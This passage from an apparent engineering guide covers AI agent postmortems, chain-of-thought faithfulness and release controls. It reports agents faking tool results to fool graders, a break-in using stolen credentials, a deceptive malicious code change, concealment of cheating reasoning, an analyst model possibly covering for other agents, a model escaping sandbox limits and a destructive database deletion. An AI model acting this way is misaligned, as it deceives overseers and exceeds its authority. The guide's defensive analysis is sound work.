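These percentages describe a selected group. The experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI chose most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used an unauthorized message board. The agents also had an unusual motive. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer in a forbidden way. OpenAI used no such scorer, but many deployers do have a model grade every run, so an agent elsewhere could correctly hold the same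 belief.

The count of 96 is probably too low, since the search missed several cases the researchers already knew about. More skilful falsification would also be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues doubt that they missed much of it, because they would have expected to find some attempts of middling skill between the crude tests and a perfect forgery. This argument is fair, but it assumes they would have recognized the middling attempts.

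OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day, seems to disagree. It confirms that models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues, however, write that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They guess that a scorer, if OpenAI had used one, would have read transcripts like these.

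Both statements could be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a separate log that the agents didn't affect. Or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the system had written it. In that case, the log could still accurately record a false result, and a monitor would have received that result too. Wijk and colleagues examined particular transcripts and counted the alterations, whereas OpenAI's claim is half a sentence without figures. A reviewer should therefore assume for now that an agent can get false results into its transcript.

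OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Wijk and colleagues similarly found only rare and weak reasoning about evading people.

The transcripts also had more ordinary gaps. To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from a copy of the message board and had a model search the transcripts for the step that wrote each one. The model found the step for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' working environments reset.

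Individual actions had no timestamps either, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. Half of the estimates were off by about 12 seconds or less, but the worst was off by roughly nine hours. A postmortem that depends on which of two agents acted first could get the order wrong where few times are known.

### The chain of thought

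The agents were far less careful in their chains of thought, where they reasoned openly about faking their transcripts. They didn't seem to try to hide this, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Without the reasoning, the researchers would have seen some odd outputs and had little idea what they were for.

Reasoning isn't always this informative. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both now long superseded, and found acknowledgment rates as low as 25 percent, according to *Why Models Know But Don't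 Say* (2026).

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models, and compares the model's reasoning with the answer the user sees.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A reviewer with only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases, compared with about one in eight for a reviewer who also had the reasoning. This strongly supports storing the reasoning where a provider makes it available. But the method searches for words related to the hint, so it may count cases where the model mentions the hint only to dismiss it.

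Measured faithfulness depends a good deal on how acknowledgments are counted. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied two automatic methods and got an overall faithfulness of 69.7 percent from one and 82.6 percent from the other. The largest gap between the methods, 43 percentage points, was for hints that encourage a model to agree with somebody's opinion. In every family of models, hints that applied social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints that involved breaking a rule. If this carries over to agents, the refund agent would be less likely to mention a customer's insistence in its reasoning than an answer it had found in a file it wasn't supposed to open.

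These rates determine how much a reviewer can conclude when the reasoning doesn't mention an influence. Suppose the shop's team thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the memory note influenced a wrong refund, then finds no mention of the note in the reasoning. Assume also that the reasoning never mentions a note that had no influence. If the reasoning mentions real influences 82.6 percent of the time, the chance that the note mattered falls to 0.174 / 1.174, or about 15 percent. With a rate of 69.7 percent, it falls to 23 percent. With a rate of 25 percent, it falls to 43 percent, so the missing mention barely changes the team's estimate.

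An explicit plan in an agent's reasoning is better evidence than the absence of one. A hint can change a model's answer to a question without any intermediate steps, but an agent that works for hours has to keep track of what it is doing, and much of that appears in its reasoning. When an agent writes that it will fake a result and then does so, a reviewer has good grounds for thinking the act was deliberate, although the reasons the agent gives may not be the real ones. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work on "Reasoning Theater", which measured models' internal activity and showed that some settle on an answer early and then continue to produce reasoning for show.

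A developer can also destroy this evidence by accident. In an experiment at OpenAI in March 2025, Baker and colleagues found that penalties taught a model to hide its reasoning about cheating. The model kept cheating, and the cheating was harder to find than before the penalties. Ezell and colleagues cite this as an effect of strong pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the agents in July made no effort to disguise theirs.

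A model's reasoning can also be hard to read even when the model isn't trying to hide it. Wijk and colleagues found snippets difficult to interpret without much surrounding context, and they mark parts of their paraphrases as uncertain. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Results from one model may not apply to the next, so a team that relies on reasoning should repeat a test like the one with hints whenever it changes models.

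OpenAI nevertheless relies heavily on agents' written reasoning. It reports that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI revised the system after the incident, so this result is a poor guide to how well the system would detect the next one.

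### The explanation afterwards

Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, and many news reports treated the answer as a confession. The model generated that answer from the text of the run and Crane's question. An engineer interviewed after an incident may remember things that no log contains, such as a graph she glanced at, but an agent has only the text in its context and any notes it has saved. Its explanation can select and interpret parts of a complete transcript, but it can't be relied on to add facts.

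Some of the statements in the agent's confession are easy to check against other records, which are better evidence than the confession itself. Crane's prompt would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, a list of tool calls would show whether the agent had read Railway's documentation, and the stored system prompt would show whether it quoted its rules correctly.

The reason for the deletion is harder to establish. A list of tool calls doesn't show which steps were guesses, and the agent's later description of its state of mind may simply be what a reader would infer from the transcript. Models may have some ability to report on their own internal processing, but a reviewer can't assume that it works in a case like this. The wording of the question also affects the answer. A model trained to please its users may well apologize if asked "Why did you delete it?" and defend the deletion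 if asked "What made the deletion look safe?"

A team can test an agent's explanation of a mistake by giving the transcript to a different model, presenting the run as that model's own, and asking the same question. If the second model gives much the same explanation, the first explanation probably contained no special knowledge of the choice. The team can also ask the original model about a mistake it didn't make, such as a deletion that never happened. If it apologizes anyway, its apologies are weak evidence of what it actually did.

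An agent's explanation of its own error can leave out important causes. Asked about a wrong refund, the refund agent might reply that it had failed to verify the customer's identity. This is true and sounds like a cause, but it leaves out the memory note and the new order of search results, whose effects the team identified only by replaying the run many times. The agent could hardly know about those effects from a single run, so its explanation would be a reasonable hypothesis at best.

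An agent's explanations are still worth collecting, because they take almost no effort to get and can direct an engineer to the relevant page of a long transcript. Sometimes they are all that outsiders have. In the PocketOS case, the rules that the agent quoted are the best public clue to its instructions. The team should save the original transcript before asking anything, then ask in a copy with the tools switched off, so that the agent can't respond by attempting a repair.

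### Models as incident analysts

The evidence from the July incident included 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days. They think a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, though they also describe their analysts as "often-unreliable AI agents".

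About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that Wijk and colleagues used for their analysts. Nearly all of the others ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues warn that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the analysts. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity that it recognized as out of scope, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to cover for them. The researchers noticed no specific case of lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught one.

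Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in the analysis their agents did. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which came to light in follow-up work. A later search designed for the purpose still missed a falsification by the agent that had started the message board. The researchers think that a reasonable human researcher, given the same instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the mistakes.

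Less obviously, GPT-5.6 Sol was often biased toward whichever agent it was reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

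This sort of bias is dangerous in a postmortem because the result resembles a good blameless review. A model that adopts the agent's point of view will write a fluent account of why each action made sense. A reviewer should therefore ask for the sequence of actions separately from any explanation of why the agent took them.

Using another company's model would reduce the worry about collusion but not about mistakes, and the developer may be unwilling to send its transcripts to a competitor. A team can deal with invented evidence more directly by requiring the analyst to quote the transcript for every claim and having an ordinary program check that each quotation appears in the transcript.

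Missed evidence is harder to deal with, but a team can estimate how much there is by mixing transcripts with known faults into the set. If the analyst finds 14 of 20 planted cases, it catches about 70 percent, so a count of 96 real cases would suggest a true total of about 137. This estimate is probably still too low, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, but it is better than treating the analyst's count as complete.

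### Ranking the evidence

**Records kept outside the agent's reach** are the most trustworthy, because the agent can't rewrite them and they don't depend on its description of events. For the shop's refunds, these are the payment company's records of who received money. For PocketOS, they are Railway's server logs. Such records also helped connect the July attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files.

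However, the team has to check that a record is outside the agent's reach, and that may stop being true during an incident. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but they couldn't rule it out. These records also tend to contain little about why the agent acted. The payment company knows that a stranger received $63, but not which search led to the refund.

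**Harness logs** come next. The harness writes them, so a model can't leave out a tool call. But the harness records what the tools return, so an agent that can interfere with its tools may be able to get false results into the log. Sending each entry immediately to an append-only store protects the log from later editing, but not from results that were false when recorded. Running the harness and its tools on machines the agent can't alter would bring the log close to the top of the ranking. Either way, the log would be the main source for the postmortem, because it is usually the only record of the agent's whole sequence of steps.

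**Reasoning** is weaker evidence because the model writes it and may leave out something that influenced its action. It is stronger evidence than a later explanation because the model writes it before acting, when it can't yet respond to the outcome or to a reviewer's question. It is also often the only evidence of a plan, including a plan to falsify the stronger records. In the July reasoning, the agents discussed faking tool calls. A team that had kept only the tool calls because they were more reliable would have discarded that discussion.

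**Explanations the agent gives after the event** rank last as evidence, because they can be shaped by the question as much as by what happened in the run, and they usually rest on records the team can read directly. A report should label them as the agent's account and never use one as the sole support for a finding. An analysis by another model has no fixed rank because it is only as good as the passages it cites, so the reviewer should rank those passages instead.

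When two records conflict, the team should normally accept the more trusted one, but it also has to explain the conflict. If the payment company lists 47 refunds and the harness log shows 46, the team has to correct the total and find out why the log is missing a refund, because the same gap could affect every other run the team is relying on.

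## Controlling changes to an agent

The shop's team couldn't find the cause of the 46 wrong refunds in its deployment log because the log covered only the team's own releases. To control changes to an agent, a team first has to list everything that can alter the agent's behavior.

### What counts as a change

| What can change | Who controls it | Can the deployer keep versions? | Can the deployer undo a change? |
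|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer; the deployer picks from the versions on offer | Yes, if each version has its own name | Only while the developer still offers the old version |
| The provider's servers, default settings and unannounced model updates | The provider | No | No |
| System prompt | The deployer, or the vendor of a ready-made agent | Yes, as a text file | Yes, in minutes |
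| Harness | The deployer, or the vendor of a ready-made agent | Yes, as code | Yes, though runs in progress may break |
| Tool definitions and the format of tool results | Whoever runs the tool, often another team or company | For its own tools | For its own tools |
| Memory | The agent, which writes the notes | Yes, by saving regular copies | Yes, but restoring an old copy also deletes useful newer notes |
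| Retrieved documents | Staff for internal documents, anyone at all for web pages | Internal documents; for the web, only copies of the pages the agent read | Internal documents; on the web it can only block a page |

In their survey of 355 papers on agent engineering, Ge and colleagues warn that changing a prompt, model or interface can alter behavior that a team has already accepted. Teams usually defend against this by pinning the model version, which means requesting it by its exact name so that the provider can't substitute a newer one. Pinning addresses only the first row of the table.

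A company that uses a ready-made agent also gives up control of the prompt and the harness. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made it worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes also affected a kit that other companies use to build agents. They didn't affect the API, so a company that called the same models from its own harness would have seen no change.

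The system prompt is only part of an agent's configuration, though outsiders often treat it as the whole. xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts after an incident in May 2025. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Elon Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects further training or a server-side adjustment, but different search results could also explain the change. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" when somebody asked the company to disclose its other controls as well.

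The shop can at least make changes visible. For every run, its harness can record the model version, the tool versions and a fingerprint of the system prompt and memory store. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any character of the text does. A new fingerprint on Friday would have led the engineer to the note about surnames. To detect changes in the parts it can't version, the shop can send the agent the same test requests every day and watch for a shift in the results. This will catch a large change at the provider but probably miss a small one.

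### A release from pinning to rollback

Suppose the shop's provider is about to withdraw the 14 August model version, so the shop has to move its refund agent to a newer version.

The team first puts the new model version, system prompt, harness and tool definitions into one numbered package, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit the next. Anthropic, for example, spends time before each launch tuning Claude Code to the new model. If the team later has to roll back, it should restore the whole package, because nobody has tested the old model with the new prompt.

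The package then has to pass an evaluation suite, a set of test tasks with a way of scoring each one. The shop's suite has 400 past requests, including the 46 that went wrong, and runs them against a copy of the orders database. A state check tests whether each refund went to the right order, and a model grader scores the replies. The suite is a gate if a low score blocks the release. The team should choose the passing score beforehand, or it will be tempted to explain away a disappointing result.

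That score is hard to choose because results vary by chance. An agent that passes 95 percent of tasks on average will score from about 93 to 97 percent on a set of 400. If the shop refused every package that scored lower than the last one, it would block almost half of the harmless ones. A better rule allows an overall drop of two or three points but no failures on tests with a fixed answer, such as whether the refund tool refuses an order that belongs to someone else.

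A version that passes the gate goes to a canary release, which sends it a small share of live requests while the old version handles the rest. The team should compare the two over the same days, because weekend complaints may differ from weekday ones. It should assign each customer to one version so that no conversation switches halfway. The new version also needs its own copy of the memory store. Otherwise its notes will reach the old version, and the two will start to resemble each other.

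If the canary looks healthy, the team raises its share in steps and waits at each one. If it doesn't, the team goes back to the old package and deletes the notes the new version wrote.

Runs in progress complicate both releases and rollbacks. A refund takes seconds, but a research or coding agent may work for hours, and an update partway through can leave it with tools that no longer match its plan. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic handled this in its research agent by keeping both versions running and shifting traffic gradually, so that agents could finish on the version they had started with. This works for an ordinary release, but in a rollback it would leave the faulty version running for hours, so a team has to decide whether stopping its tasks partway is worse than letting it finish them badly.

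### An error budget for the refund agent

A service-level objective is a target for the share of tasks that succeed over a period. The error budget is the number of failures the target allows. If the shop's agent handles 20,000 tasks a month and the target is 99 percent, the budget is 200 failures. While some of the budget remains, the team can release changes freely. Once the agent has used it up, the team halts all releases except repairs until the next month.

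The 46 wrong refunds would have used 23 percent of a month's error budget in one weekend. At that rate the budget would run out in less than nine days, and many teams set an alert for errors that use it this quickly. But the alert only works if the wrong refunds are counted as failures, and the agent's success rate measured by status codes was 100 percent.

A model grader can count failures, but its mistakes may outnumber the agent's. Suppose the agent fails 200 of 20,000 tasks, which meets its target. If the grader catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good tasks, it will flag 180 bad tasks and 396 good ones, for a total of 576. The dashboard will then show 97.1 percent success and report that the agent has exceeded its error budget. Even an agent that never failed would appear to miss the target, because the grader would flag 400 good tasks.

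The team can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

true failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is right, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. From the same 576 flags, the team would estimate 312 failures if it assumed a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent, and 87 if it assumed 2.5 percent. To measure a 2 percent false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, staff would have to check about 3,000 good tasks by hand. It takes less work to read the 576 flagged tasks and count the real failures, which would take under ten hours at a minute each. That count would still leave out the 20 failures the grader missed.

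A canary may also handle too few tasks to show whether the new version fails more often. Suppose a 1 percent canary gets 200 tasks in a month. About 2 of them would fail at the old failure rate, and about 4 would fail if the rate doubled. But an agent whose failure rate hadn't changed would still produce 4 or more failures about 14 percent of the time, and one whose rate had doubled would produce 2 or fewer about 24 percent of the time. The canary needs roughly 1,000 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5 percent significance level.

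| Canary's share of traffic | Tasks in a month | Failures at the old rate | Failures if the rate doubles | Time to reach 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 4 | 5 months |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 1 month |
| 10% | 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 15 days |
| 50% | 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 3 days |

These figures assume that the shop counts failures perfectly. If it relies on the grader's unchecked flags, it needs about 3,100 tasks. Canaries suit frequent, obvious faults better than an agent's faults, which are often infrequent and hard to spot. The connection limit that broke the shop's checkout would have been much easier to catch, since a handful of servers with the new value would have started failing within minutes.

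A canary can be larger if the failures are mild. Giving 1,000 tasks to a version with twice the failure rate causes about 10 extra failures, which is acceptable if they are clumsy replies. But the error budget counts every failure equally. In a month of 20,000 tasks, 200 clumsy replies give a success rate of 99 percent. If the agent instead deletes the orders database once and makes no other mistakes, the rate is 99.995 percent, and the team may go on releasing.

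Setting separate targets helps with failures of moderate severity. The shop could allow 200 clumsy replies a month but only 10 wrong refunds. Separate targets don't help with the deleted database, because the only sensible allowance is zero. If an agent does something that bad once in 100,000 tasks, the shop can expect it about every five months, and any given month will be clean 82 percent of the time, so a clean record is very weak evidence that the risk is low. The shop has to prevent such an action with permissions. It can then count the agent's blocked attempts, which do no damage and happen sooner than a successful one would.

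### Good scores for a bad update

Developers' postmortems are the best evidence of how well these gates work. Several are about chatbots, but the faults arose in components that agents also have.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, yet it passed almost every check the company had. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined training changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The launch evaluations generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

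The A/B test might not have caught the problem even with more users. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn them. A flattering model will do well in a test of whether users feel pleased. OpenAI had plenty of users to test on, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A release gate needs at least one measure that the developer didn't also use as a reward in training.

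OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the rollout and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It patched the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, had called OpenAI's first statement relatively thin but compared this account to a good outage postmortem.

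Blocking launches because of testers' impressions can also stop useful updates, and OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how often. The company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o, and testers may have had doubts about the good ones too. Without a record of those doubts, nobody can say how many useful updates the new rule would stop.

### Changes that went around the gate

xAI already had a review process for Grok's prompt when somebody made the "white genocide" edit in May 2025. The company's explanation, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes, was that the person had circumvented the review. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* gives the time of the edit as 3:15 in the morning and speculates about Musk's involvement, while conceding that it has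 no proof. Users noticed the odd replies the same day, and a New York Times reporter documented them.

xAI reversed the edit. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists its other remedies: published prompts, extra checks so that employees can't change the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had blamed an unauthorized edit for an incident in February as well, so whatever it did then hadn't closed the gap. A prompt is as easy to break as it is to repair. A rule that people must seek review is much weaker than a system that won't accept an unreviewed edit.

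In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the cause this time was an update to an "upstream code path" that had brought old instructions back into use, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Controls on editing the prompt would not necessarily catch this, because the code that assembles the model's input can alter it too. A more reliable check is to save the complete text the model receives for a few sample posts, before and after each release, and have a reviewer read the differences, which would probably have revealed the old instructions.

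xAI found the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of the input and rerunning the model to see what difference each part makes. One of them told Grok to reply to a post "just like a human" and keep it engaging, which a reviewer might well have approved. In a thread full of hate speech, it led Grok to join in. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system around it.

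The old instructions may be only part of the explanation. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a post in which Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but couldn't solve the problem because there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. If he was right, the instructions triggered a tendency in the model that remained after xAI deleted them.

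Removing the code also didn't remove what Grok had written. A week later, Willison (2025) quoted xAI on a fault in the next version, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and used it in its answer. xAI couldn't remove the meme from the web, so it adjusted the prompt instead.

### Faults that averages hide

In August 2025 Anthropic introduced three faults into the servers that run its Claude models. None of the company's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks or canary groups caught the problem, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025).

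The first fault sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse as a result. It would have affected one or two of the 200 tasks in a canary like the shop's. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A routine change in how the servers shared traffic then raised the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour.

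Misrouting affected some users much more than the average. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests from the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message misrouted, while the rest saw normal performance, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Measuring the failure rate per user would have shown this pattern sooner than measuring it across all requests.

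The other two faults affected how the servers choose tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a repair, and repairs need the same checks before release as any other change. Anthropic had been using a workaround for a rounding problem. In August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, in which the software sometimes discarded the most likely token. This happened only with certain batch sizes and could depend on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

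Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the investigation, because engineers couldn't freely read the conversations that had gone wrong. The company responded with more sensitive evaluations, a test for unexpected characters, tools for investigating complaints without exposing private text, and a plan to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Deployers couldn't have found any of the three faults in their own change logs, because Sonnet 4's name and weights stayed the same throughout.

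The Claude Code changes of 2026 were in the harness and the prompt, and each got past a different check. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten long waits. Anthropic's evaluations had correctly shown slightly lower intelligence, but the team misjudged what users wanted and accepted the drop in exchange for speed. Users disagreed with this tradeoff, though most never changed the setting.

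The second change was meant to save money when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour. It should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude had less and less record of why it had done things. The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its models for review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is weak evidence because it covers only one known bug, and a reviewer that raises many false alarms could also have found it.

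The third was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no drop in the chosen evaluations. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Differences of that size are easy to miss. If one prompt passes 95 percent of tasks and another passes 92 percent, a team needs about 1,060 tasks per prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, although it needs fewer if it tests both prompts on the same tasks.

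By 14 April, Fortune was reporting the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had begun to investigate in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. It had given almost the same explanation in 2025. The earlier remedies mostly concerned the servers, which Anthropic says it could immediately rule out in 2026, so the repeated explanation doesn't necessarily mean those remedies had failed.

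### How long the bad changes lasted

| Change | Went live | Developer reversed or fixed it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | 4 days |
| Grok's prompt | 14 May 2025 | By 15 May | Under 2 days |
| Grok's old instructions | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September, then in stages to 18 September | 30 days or more |
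| Stray characters in Claude's output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude's discarded tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September, depending on the model | 9 to 18 days |
| Claude Code's reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code's cleared reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code's word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

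Failures that anyone could recognize from one screenshot lasted hours or days, while those that made a model somewhat worse at its work mostly lasted weeks. The word limits are an exception, but Anthropic was already looking for faults when it released them. Once a company had decided to reverse a change, doing so seldom took more than a day. Faster rollback would therefore have saved little time compared with faster recognition. In both of its postmortems, Anthropic gives much of the credit for recognizing the problems to users who sent in specific examples.

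Anthropic's remedies in 2026 resemble the release process the shop would follow. Anthropic now requires a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever Claude Code's system prompt changes. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a wait at partial release that gives slow problems time to appear. More staff will use the public version.

Stricter gates also slow down repairs. On Sunday night, OpenAI could limit the damage from its GPT-4o update because it could rewrite the system prompt within hours. A team should let an engineer restore a recently tested package without running the test suite again. New wording counts as a new change, so even in an emergency it should pass at least a short version of the suite first.

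### Holding a model back

Two of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show gates stopping a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff monitored access to it. In one case it was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, and the model got around the restrictions on its test environment to make one. Earlier models had given up at that point, so the existing evaluations hadn't covered such persistence.

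After several incidents like this, OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that examines the whole run instead of single actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

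This amounts to a canary release with staff in place of customers. It worked despite the small numbers because people were watching closely and a single incident was alarming enough to act on. The shop's calculation applies to failures that matter only when they become more common. For severe failures, a team learns more from reading a few hundred runs carefully than from counting failures across thousands of runs.

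The evidence for the restart is weaker than the evidence for the pause. OpenAI gives no catch rate, and it notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misbehavior. What it counts as low severity is also debatable. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. This may matter little on a disposable test machine, but it belongs in the record as a near miss. The pause also couldn't undo the submission to GitHub. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

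OpenAI based a similar evaluation on the July break-in at Hugging Face. It tests whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are the developer's own figures, and the zero is less reassuring if there were few cases.

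GPT-6 Astra's clean test result did not carry over to the next version. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected in October, but that OpenAI held it back in late September after internal tests. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about the work it had done. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to let this sort of behavior block a launch, and here it did. The tests may have been different from the one on which GPT-6 Astra scored zero, so it's unclear whether the newer model had become worse or OpenAI had tested more thoroughly.

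On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports a delay of nearly two months and says OpenAI scrapped the earlier version to establish stronger safeguards. A deployer deciding whether to adopt GPT-6.2 should ask how it scored on the tests that stopped GPT-6.1's release. A pass on those tests would be stronger evidence than a pass on most tests, because GPT-6.1 failed them.

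## Controlling the changes an agent makes

A release process controls which version of an agent goes live, but not what the agent does afterwards. An agent that can restart servers, edit settings or delete storage may change live systems hundreds of times a day, and none of those changes goes through an evaluation suite or a canary release. Companies already have rules for people who make such changes, and most schemes for controlling agents' changes start from those rules.

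### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that nobody can carry out a sensitive operation alone. Accountants use it to prevent fraud. For example, the clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it. In software, someone other than the engineer who wrote a change must approve it before it reaches the live system. Usually a colleague on the same team reads the change, which engineers call peer review. Some companies also have a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that meets to approve releases.

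The best-known evidence on such boards comes from the research group DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment). In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) reported that teams that needed approval from outside the team released less often and took longer to get changes live and to recover from failures. The share of their changes that failed was no lower. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes made no measurable difference.

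The finding is based on yearly online surveys from 2014 to 2017, with about 23,000 responses from some 2,000 organizations. Respondents described their approval process and estimated their team's performance, and the researchers looked for correlations between the two. A correlation can't show that the boards caused the slowness. A bank may have both a board and slow releases because its system is old and fragile. The researchers recruited partly through mailing lists, social media and referrals, so people already interested in DevOps were probably overrepresented. The failure rate also counts a brief glitch and a two-day outage equally, so a board could prevent a few very bad outages without the survey detecting it.

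Still, the result has a plausible explanation that also applies to agents. A board member who sees forty changes in an afternoon knows much less about each one than a colleague who works on the same code, and someone who approves an agent's actions from a queue is in much the same position.

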